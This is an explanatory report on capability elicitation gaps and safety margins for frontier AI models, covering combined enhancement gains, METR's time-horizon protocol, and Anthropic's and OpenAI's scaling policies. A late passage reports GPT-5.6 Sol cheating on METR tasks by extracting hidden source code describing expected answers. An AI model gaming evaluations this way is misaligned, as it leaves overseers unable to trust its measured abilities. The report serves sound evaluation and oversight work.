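Testers often know how much each technique adds alone but not how much the techniques add together. Multiplying the separate gains assumes that each technique helps as much when added to the others as it does alone. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain to be much lower than the product, at least for techniques aimed at the same task. Two such techniques may correct the same mistakes. But few papers report both separate and combined results, so they could not test this in their survey.

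The survey's highest gains all come from combinations of techniques: 220 for WebGPT with best-of-n sampling, 2,400 for Minerva with a majority vote, and 3,900 for InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues say these gains suggest large benefits from combining techniques, but they have little confidence in that conclusion because they doubt each number. The InstructGPT figure is no evidence for it, because they calculated that figure by multiplying two separate gains.

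Later experiments do not support a single rule. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a small model on 500 factual questions with fine-tuning, a reasoning scaffold, both, or neither. The plain model scored 55.0%. Fine-tuning alone added nothing and the scaffold alone added 3.5 points, but together they added 17.7 points. The fine-tuning plausibly taught the model to use the scaffold. A tester who tried each technique only on its own would have missed most of this gain.

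Combining prompts and fine-tuning usually seems worthwhile. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) found that using both gave the best result for seven of nine model-dataset pairs. The benefit can also depend on the model. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a search method raised the software-repair score of a trained 30-billion-parameter model from 63.5% to 71.2%, but that of a 4-billion-parameter model only from 38.9% to 40.7%.

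Whether two gains overlap can depend on the unit used to measure them. In the chemistry example, the better prompt alone added 34.6 points and fine-tuning alone added 56.4, a sum of 91.0, but both together added 81.7. On a straight scaling line, the combined compute-equivalent gain would therefore be less than the product of the separate gains. Measured in odds of success, the prompt alone multiplied them by 5.4 and fine-tuning alone by 13.9, a product of 75, but both together multiplied them by about 200. On an S-shaped curve, the combined compute-equivalent gain would therefore exceed the product of the separate gains.

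For techniques that do similar jobs, a reasonable range for the combined gain runs from the largest single gain to the product of all the gains. The actual result can fall outside this range, since a combination can make a model worse, and *Humains-Junior* reported a larger gain than its separate results predicted. If the result matters to a safety decision, testers should run the strongest combination their resources allow.

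### The SaferAI forecast

In a forecast for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, Eli and Joel tried to estimate the "total CEG", the gain from the best affordable combination of the techniques available at a given date. They estimated it for an "average task", a hypothetical task meant to represent those that matter for risk.

They began with the gains in the 2023 survey, added some newer techniques, and lowered the figures for techniques that help with only a few kinds of task. For example, they multiplied WebGPT's gain of about 20 on question answering by 2/5 to get 8. This adjustment is probably too small. If a technique has a gain of 20 on two-fifths of tasks and no effect on the rest, the geometric mean of its gains across all tasks is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

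Next, they combined the techniques within each category, guessing how much each one overlaps with earlier ones. They gave Toolformer a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, so adding it multiplied the tools total by 7^0.3, or about 1.8. By late 2023, the category totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

To combine the categories, they kept the largest total in full and reduced each of the others by a further power of 0.6:

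169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

The trend they fitted to such totals rises tenfold each year. They chose 0.6 by judgement, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The growth rates are theirs, and the totals come from applying their formula to the same five categories.

| Constant | Growth per year | Total gain by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 times | about 1,200 |
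| 0.45 | about 6 times | about 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 10 times | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | about 40 times | about 2.4 million |

Multiplying the categories without any reduction would give about 860 million.

One reason Eli and Joel did not choose a lower constant was a result on HotpotQA. They estimated a gain of about 4 from ReAct, about 400 from LATS, and about 1,850 from both together, which is slightly more than the product of the first two. This is weak evidence because the numbers rely on the same two-point line as the survey's estimate for LATS. That estimate already used ReAct as its baseline. If Eli and Joel's 400 has the same origin, multiplying it by ReAct's gain automatically gives the combined gain, so the result doesn't test whether the two gains multiply.

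The category totals have problems too. Adding a technique with an assigned exponent of 0 should leave the data total unchanged, but the total rises from 30 to 134. Either the table omits an entry or the step is a mistake. If it is a mistake, correcting it lowers the overall total from 45,000 to about 19,000.

Eli and Joel caution against taking the growth rate too seriously. They also expect gains on some tasks to have a ceiling. They think no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would keep GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000. Their formula's average for late 2023 is already higher than that, so the formula can't apply to every model.

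Growth of ten times a year would mean a further factor of 1,000 between late 2023 and late 2026. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by applying three years of new techniques to a 2023 model. Reasoning training's gain of roughly 10 times could account for about one year of that growth on the tests that suit it. Anthropic's informal figure of 3 times a year is a little below the bottom of Eli and Joel's range.

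There is little sign that scaffolds improve steadily. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent. The success rate on 50 software repairs did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal a small improvement, and the releases cover months rather than years. Still, occasional large jumps, such as the one from reasoning training, fit the evidence better than a tenfold gain every year.

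### Why the gap grows after release

The gain that someone could reach with a finished model keeps rising, even though the model stays the same. In the invented example, the reachable gain was 100 and the test captured 20, so the gap was 5. If new techniques triple the reachable gain within a year, the gap grows to 300 ÷ 20 = 15. If the testers repeat the test with better methods and capture 60, the gap returns to 5.

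Part of the growth comes from people learning to train the same model better. *SWE-TRACE* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, until it solved 38.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Earlier work that started from the same weights had reached 27.6% with one kind of training and 33.4% with another.

Newer models can also help people get more out of older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The small model scored 0.489 alone, 0.764 on average with a scaffold, and 0.912 with the best one. A harness based on human design reached 0.939. All 72 runs beat the unaided model, and the quality of the model writing the scaffold mattered more than how often it could test its work. Stronger target models benefited less because they left fewer errors to correct. An attacker with an old model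 may need less skill each year, because a newer model can do more of the engineering.

The gap can grow when nobody is trying to improve the model. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) gave two fixed models older and newer versions of ordinary programs. The models did better with the newest version than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and program. In QGIS, a mapping program, one model's success rate rose from 41% to 69% and the other's from 33% to 65%. Developers had improved the programs for human users.

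These increases will not continue at the same rate forever. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some techniques, such as majority voting, are one-time gains, while tools, training data and agent programs could improve much further. Progress at the frontier is also a poor guide to how much an old model will improve, because some new techniques work only on larger models. For a stolen or openly released model, the trend that matters is how much that single model improves as new techniques appear. Eli and Joel wanted to measure this trend but could not, because their data came from papers that used many different models. They recommended experiments that keep the model fixed and measure its performance without converting the result into compute.

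## Turning the estimate into a safety margin

The remaining gap is an estimate of how much more someone could get out of the tested model. By the next round of tests, the developer will usually also have trained the model further or built a stronger one, so a safety margin has to cover that growth too. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark related to the danger and decide what score would make a model dangerous.
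2. Estimate the remaining gap, G, as a multiple of training compute.
3. Estimate S, the factor by which effective training compute will grow before the next test is finished.
4. Multiply G by S, convert the result into points with the benchmark's scaling curve, and subtract those points from the dangerous score.

If each tenfold increase in compute adds D points, the developer should act at the dangerous score minus D × log₁₀(G × S).

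Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous at 60% on a hacking benchmark, and that ten times the compute adds 10 points. A G of 5 then adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, to the safety margin. If effective compute will grow fourfold before the next test, S is 4 and adds another 6 points. The developer should therefore act when the model scores 47%, for example by restricting access or tightening security.

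S has to include better training methods as well as more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, on top of actual growth in compute. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. It also includes progress in post-training, so it may overlap with a separate forecast of better elicitation.

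### Allowing for uncertainty

If 5 is the median estimate of G, the true gap is as likely to be above 5 as below it, so a model that scores 47% has an even chance of reaching the dangerous level before the next test.

Errors in a multiple are easiest to describe on a log scale, where being four times too high and four times too low are errors of the same size. Suppose the median estimate is 5 and one standard deviation is a factor of 4. The true gap then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.25 and 20. Its 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, at 5 × 4^1.645, or about 49. Multiplying by an S of 4 gives 196, which corresponds to 23 points, so the developer should act at about 37%.

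The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

| Chance of reaching the dangerous level before the next test | Score at which to act |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 28% |

The last two rows need more caution than the others because they depend on the far end of the distribution, and nobody has measured enough remaining gaps to know how often one exceeds 100.

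Better knowledge of G can make the margin much smaller. If further experiments reduced the standard deviation from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2, the 95th percentile of G would fall from 49 to about 16, and the developer could wait until 42% instead of 37%.

The test score also has sampling error. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score in this range has a standard error of about 5 points. A developer who made a separate 95% allowance for this error would have to act at a score of about 30%. That is stricter than necessary, because the two errors are unlikely to both be large and in the same direction. The uncertainty in G corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 points (10 × log₁₀ 4). If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(6² + 5²), or about 8 points, and the developer should act at about 34%.

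### Steeper curves and scores near the ceiling

If ten times the compute adds 20 points instead of 10, the same G and S correspond to 26 points, and the developer should act at a score of 34%. Using the 95th percentile of G lowers that threshold to 14%, which many harmless models would exceed.

The slope matters this much only when the estimate of G comes from somewhere else, such as a published gain on another benchmark. Suppose the testers found that better elicitation would add 7 points on this same benchmark. That is a G of 5 on the first curve and 2.2 on the steeper one, but it converts back to 7 points on both, so the testers can subtract the 7 points directly and use the curve only for S.

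Applying a gain from a benchmark with a flat curve to another benchmark can cause large errors. For example, the fitted gain of 1,700 for Minerva's cleaned data on MATH would subtract 32 points here.

A straight line gives the wrong threshold for action near a benchmark's ceiling. On an S-shaped curve where the log-odds of success rise by 0.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, a G × S of 20 puts the threshold 0.52 below the dangerous score in log-odds. If a score of 60% is dangerous, the developer should act at 47%, as before. If the dangerous score is 95%, the threshold is 92% on the curve, compared with 82% on the straight line.

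A margin of 3 points is too small to be useful on a test of 100 tasks. The standard error at 92% is almost 3 points, so whether the developer acts could easily depend on luck. A few faulty questions could also keep every model below 92%. The developer needs a harder benchmark, where the dangerous level is nearer the middle of the scale.

### A margin in hours

Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to convert compute into hours for tests that measure time horizons. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

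A G × S of 20 would therefore multiply the horizon by 20^0.454, or about 3.9. If a model became dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, the developer should act at about 10 hours. At the 95th percentile of G, the multiplier is 11, so the developer should act at less than 4 hours.

The evidence for this exchange rate is limited. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The horizon also levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this improved the fit but left some flattening. If the flattening is real, extra compute adds less to the horizon of a large model, and a smaller margin would be enough.

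The margin can lower a decision threshold into the range that a test can measure. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If the margin lowered a threshold from 40 hours to 10, testers could tell whether a model had reached it.

### METR's example protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol showing how a developer might use task length to decide on precautions. The protocol covers AI systems that could do serious harm on their own, including systems that a thief has stolen and set to work. It sorts tasks into levels, where level L contains tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes.

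Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add up the averages. The total, also called L, gives a horizon of H = 4^L / 60 hours. The table shows two of METR's invented examples.

| Level | Time a person needs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
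| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total L | | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Horizon H | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Raising the success rate at any level by 0.1 increases H by about 15%. METR would not trust the second model's score, because a model that can do month-long tasks should not fail so many short ones. Such a pattern could come from poor elicitation or from hard tasks that a model can pass by guessing.

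The developer then adjusts H for the further training and elicitation that its plans make possible. METR gives no formula for the adjustment. It refers to its experiment with GPT-4 for a rough idea of elicitation gaps and suggests measuring how H grows with effective compute and elicitation effort.

The developer compares the adjusted score with thresholds that depend on how likely a model of that ability is to cause a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. METR was not ready to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very conservative bound. If the measured horizon is below 1 hour, keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The 0.1% figure comes from an example in which a developer accepts a 1% risk over its whole existence, a level METR says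 is far higher than most industries would tolerate.

At the exchange rate found by Whitfill and colleagues, a fourfold increase in compute would raise a 1-hour horizon to about 1.9 hours, and a remaining gap of 5 would raise it further to about 3.9 hours. The comparison is rough because H and the later time horizon are different measures. But it suggests that the bound relies heavily on METR's judgement that a model able to do a few hours of work could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

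The protocol handles sampling error by repeating the tasks. If a developer needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer can run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for stopping once the result looks good. Otherwise, the developer treats the model as above the threshold. METR saw little benefit in requiring 99% confidence, because the correct position of the threshold is much more uncertain than the score.

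H measures average success, which suits dangers that arise only if many steps succeed. A model that completes a routine task one time in ten is very unlikely to complete dozens of them in a row. For a danger that requires only one success, such as designing a weapon, METR suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them among attempts.

### A projection for a real model

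By late 2025, the leading models' time horizons had passed 1 hour, and METR used a different calculation in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR wanted an upper bound on the time horizon of any model OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's current horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, then projecting the trend forward. The projection started from a date before the model's release because OpenAI might already have had a similar model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

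METR thought that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours was too short for a model to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend its own computing resources. One reason was that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on tests like METR's.

The projection has no separate allowance for elicitation. Instead, METR checked whether it had badly underestimated the model. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. OpenAI's scaffold appeared to do worse than METR's. These checks suggest that the remaining gap was small, but they covered only a few set-ups. By the exchange rate above, an elicitation gap of 5 would have doubled the upper estimate to about 28 hours, past the 20-hour mark.

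A later result is consistent with the projection. In June 2026, METR (2026) used its standard method to estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, still below the upper estimate for April, though the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend regularly checking forecasts against later results. These checks would show whether developers' margins are usually too small.

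### How many months a factor of 5 or 20 is worth

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 5 in 12 months and by a factor of 20 in about 22 months.

Other growth rates give different results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. AI chips' performance per dollar also grows about 1.49-fold a year, so the amount of compute bought grows roughly 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively. The table also includes the growth in new chip capacity, which may eventually limit how fast training runs can grow.

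| Measure | Growth per year | Months for a factor of 5 | Months for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5 times | 12 | 22 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, adjusted for chip prices | 6 times | 11 | 20 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, adjusted for chip prices | 4.5 times | 13 | 24 |
| New chip capacity | 2.5 times | 21 | 39 |
| Training compute and better algorithms | 17.5 times | 7 | 13 |

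The last row multiplies the fivefold growth in compute by the 3.5-fold gain from algorithms that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. It is the most relevant row for a developer setting S, because the next model will benefit from both. At that rate, an S of 4 covers about six months of progress, compared with about ten if only compute grew.

Basing S on an old trend can make it too small. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A margin that would last a year at the slower rate lasts about five months at the faster one.

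### A larger margin or more frequent tests

A large margin leads a developer to restrict harmless models. In the invented example, a model that scores 37% would reach only 50% by the next test if the central estimate of G is right. Of every 20 models at that score, 19 would not reach the dangerous level in that time, but the developer would still have limited its customers or paid for security for all 20.

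METR's example protocol reduces this cost by making the first response cheap. Because its thresholds are deliberately cautious, METR suggests that a developer who crosses one should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protection. A company under commercial pressure may design the new tests to get the answer it wants, so METR wants independent experts to examine them.

Testing more often lets a developer use a smaller S. Halving the time between tests lowers S from 4 to 2 and shrinks the margin by 3 points. Even constant testing could reduce the margin by only 6 points, while the uncertainty in G adds 10. A developer who wants a smaller margin may therefore gain more from better elicitation experiments than from more frequent testing.

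Frequent tests also take time and money. METR considers a month and $2 million a reasonable limit for one evaluation, or $20 million a year for ten. It mentions testing at every doubling of effective compute, which would mean testing about every three months at the growth rate in the last row of the table. A month-long test would then take a third of each interval, and the developer might have to start one round before finishing the previous one.

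If the developer tests the model repeatedly and can still restrict it, the margin also doesn't have to cover years of future discoveries. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor a model's inputs and outputs and can block or limit risky uses.

The developer loses that option once the weights are public. It no longer has to allow for its own further training of the model, so S is 1, but G has to cover everything outsiders will discover while the model is still useful to them. If new techniques triple the reachable gain each year for three years, G grows from 5 to 135, and the developer should not release a model that scores above 39%. Allowing for the same uncertainty as before lowers the limit to 29%.

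Theft has the same effect as open release, but the developer does not choose when it happens. A company with weak security should therefore apply something close to the open-release margin even to a model it keeps only on its own servers. A smaller margin with frequent tests is reasonable for a well-protected model if the company can restrict it within days of a bad result.

### When no margin works

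The calculation needs a scaling curve, which some dangerous abilities don't have. If every model scores 0% on a task, the curve is flat, so D is 0 and the formula gives a margin of 0 points. A developer who followed it would take no precautions until a model could do the task. A new tool can also suddenly make a task possible, as when researchers connected a model to laboratory robots.

One way around this is to test easier parts of the dangerous task. Redwood Research includes such proxy tasks in its description of capability evaluations. A model that can't yet carry out a whole cyberattack may succeed at some of the steps, and its scores on those steps may rise smoothly with compute. The developer still has to judge how many steps a model must master before it can combine them, and can't determine that from the curve for the separate steps.

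Even a good curve covers only the abilities the benchmark tests. METR acknowledges that its protocol would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers. No margin on the model's task-length score could correct for that, since the score might stay low while the danger grew. Such a model needs a separate test of persuasion with its own margin.

A sudden break in the trend can also make a margin too small. In its projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI would have no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. Outsiders can't easily check such an assumption, so METR relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI.

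The score itself may also be too uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while a G × S of 20 changes the horizon only about fourfold.

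METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. A developer without a robust measurement has to fix the test before it can calculate a margin.

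## Margins that developers and regulators have used

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most explicit safety margin of any developer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, set voluntary rules on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. It gave numbers for the margin, the interval between tests and the effort that testers had to allow for. Later versions dropped most of these numbers.

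### The numbers in the first policy

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels. Its models at the time were at level 2, and level 3 required much tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. A model belonged at level 3 if it had certain dangerous abilities, or if post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost could bring them out. Post-training included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of. Anthropic noted that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its safety training within that budget, so refusals did not count as evidence that a model belonged below level 3.

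The 1% limit covers most of the fine-tuning in the survey that Davidson and colleagues released three months later. It would have excluded a few techniques, such as Minerva's training on cleaned data, which used about 10%, and possibly the training behind the first reasoning models. A rival company with stolen weights could use well over 1%.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. It also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The three-month rule was necessary because Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as test loss, which does not change when someone writes a better scaffold.

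Anthropic's tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning and the danger. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue while the tests were running.

### Pass marks as a hidden margin

The tests for autonomous abilities used tasks that would take a human expert about two to eight hours. One of the five sample tasks required the model to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to record users' access keys. Another required it to fine-tune an open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behave normally.

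A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. It set the warning threshold at half of the tasks to create the buffer.

The first rule is also an allowance for elicitation, possibly a larger one than the sixfold buffer. On the S-shaped curve from earlier examples, where the log-odds of success rise by 1.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes about 100 times the compute. The curve is invented, but any fairly gradual curve gives a large multiple. The allowance doesn't help with tasks that the model never completes, even if the only obstacle is a missing tool.

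Chance also affects the result. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so it would fail all ten about a third of the time.

Anthropic set other rules to limit under-elicitation. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, and had to raise the limit to allow for known improvements they had not yet built in. Someone had to read the records of failed runs and look for failures that a better scaffold or more training might fix. If Anthropic later found that under-elicitation had hidden a released model's ability to pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

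### Would a sixfold buffer have been enough?

If a model falls just short of the warning in one test, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 from the sixfold buffer. That factor has to cover any training during the next round of tests and everything the testers failed to elicit.

A factor of 1.5 is smaller than almost every published gain, including METR's modest improvement to GPT-4, which was worth about twice the training compute. The full buffer of 6x would have covered that improvement and four of the five retrieval gains that Fang and colleagues measured, but not the roughly 10x gain from reasoning training or Toolformer's gain of more than 20x.

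This comparison is too harsh on Anthropic in one respect, because most published gains are measured from a bare model, whereas its testers were supposed to use the best techniques available. The buffer therefore had to cover only the gains from techniques the testers missed and those other people invented before the next test. If that remaining gap were fivefold and effective compute grew fourfold, Anthropic would have needed a 20-fold buffer.

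New inventions alone could have used up the remainder. At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold annual growth, post-training gains grow by a factor of 1.3 in three months, which is just within 1.5. At the tenfold annual growth that Eli and Joel estimated, the three-month factor is 1.8, which exceeds 1.5.

Anthropic seems to have known about the weakness. In its 2023 policy, it accepted a small risk that a stolen level 3 model could become able to survive and spread after advances in post-training, because the size of such improvements was hard to estimate. It also suggested that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer, or a test at every doubling of effective compute.

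### What happened when Anthropic applied the policy

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. According to the review, posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions there because its techniques could not give a confident estimate.

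The missing techniques had large gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on school mathematics, and chain of thought had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Both gains are probably smaller on other kinds of task, but a tester who leaves out both techniques could easily miss a combined gain of more than 6.

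In its review, Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy later corrected this in an online discussion. He wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

This is the right kind of argument, since even a large gap doesn't matter if the distance to the threshold is larger. But it requires measuring the distance as well as the gap, and for one domain Anthropic had only rough predictions. A developer can clear a very weak model this way without much precision. Developers need the argument most as models approach the threshold, but it also becomes less reliable then.

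An earlier forecast suggests that models were not always far from triggering the warnings, at least. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, its teams informally estimated how likely the model would be to trigger them after three more months of elicitation work, without further pre-training. They put the chance at about 30% for the warning on autonomous abilities, 30% for at least one warning on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for hacking.

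Another employee argued against pausing on the basis of such a forecast. He said the warnings already came well before the danger, so pausing because a model might soon trigger one would add a second margin to the first. His argument holds if the first margin is as large as intended, but Anthropic could not confirm that for every domain. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret because some forecasters had been thinking of future versions of the tests.

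### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because new research could quickly make specific methods outdated and because the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Testers instead had to match the effort expected from likely attackers and estimate informally how much further training and research would improve a model's results.

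Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. The longer interval also gives outsiders more time to improve their techniques between tests. Over six months, gains that grow threefold a year increase by a factor of 1.7, and gains that grow tenfold a year by a factor of 3.2.

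Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required testers to use models without safety training and, at a minimum, to fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of new elicitation methods.

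To stay at the lower safety level, a model had to be unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through a fine-tuning service in the months after testing, but it gave no figure and called these effects very difficult to estimate. The wording excludes surprising advances, which may produce the largest gains. Reasoning training had appeared only a month before version 2.0, and on the tests that suited it, it improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

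Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This can protect better than a fixed buffer if the people judging the evidence are willing to find it insufficient.

The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and contains no fixed multiple for elicitation or for a buffer. It does use multiples to define a dangerous level of capability, but not to set how far below that level Anthropic should act. Its threshold for automated AI research refers to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5", and a footnote compares a 9-fold annual increase in effective compute with an 81-fold one.

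| Version | When to test or report | Allowance for what a test missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | every 4 times effective compute, and every 3 months | sixfold buffer, plus any post-training under 1% of training cost |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | 4 times effective compute, or 6 months of new techniques | headroom of unstated size |
| 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | no fixed allowance |

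A Risk Report must describe the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It covers all publicly released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. Outside experts must review a report when it covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic can also be required to commission a review by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

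Readers can examine the argument in a Risk Report, and a good report could include a better estimate of the remaining gap than a buffer chosen in advance. But the policy doesn't require such an estimate. Under version 1.0, anyone could work out that only a factor of 1.5 might be left for elicitation and object that it was too small. Readers of a Risk Report can make that kind of objection only if Anthropic chooses to publish a figure.

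In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Other developers and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and combines cheap, frequent tests with less frequent, more thorough ones. The commentary also notes that the framework does not describe the tests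 in detail.

OpenAI has to decide case by case how far below a threshold to act, because a lower bound does not determine that distance. In August 2026, it tested Astra, then unreleased, and found large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. A company that acts when it cannot rule out danger leaves a margin, but the size of that margin depends on how much doubt the company will accept.

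*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, three of which bear directly on elicitation gaps.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic 75%, Microsoft 75% | five companies at 0% |
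| Says how often it will test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | seven at 10% or below |
| Allows for later post-training enhancements | Anthropic 50%, Microsoft 50% | seven at 10% or below |

OpenAI scored highest on the first criterion because it described several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised that testers should match realistic attackers but did not quantify the effort required. Naver, a South Korean internet company, specified testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft planned to retest at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. These figures limit how much can change between tests, but they do not set a margin below a dangerous level.

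The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may test more or less carefully than its framework promises. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic earned its 100% for combining a time limit with a compute trigger, but dropped the compute trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Google DeepMind ties safeguards to Critical Capability Levels, at which a model poses a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues scored the company's description of acceptable risk at 10% because the company does not define those terms. Without a clear threshold, outsiders cannot tell how large a margin the company keeps below it. The company's technical paper on safety also does not specify the amount of elicitation effort.

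Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as attackers' skills and the falling cost of elicitation. A company that ignores these changes could keep the same margin for years while the remaining gap grows.

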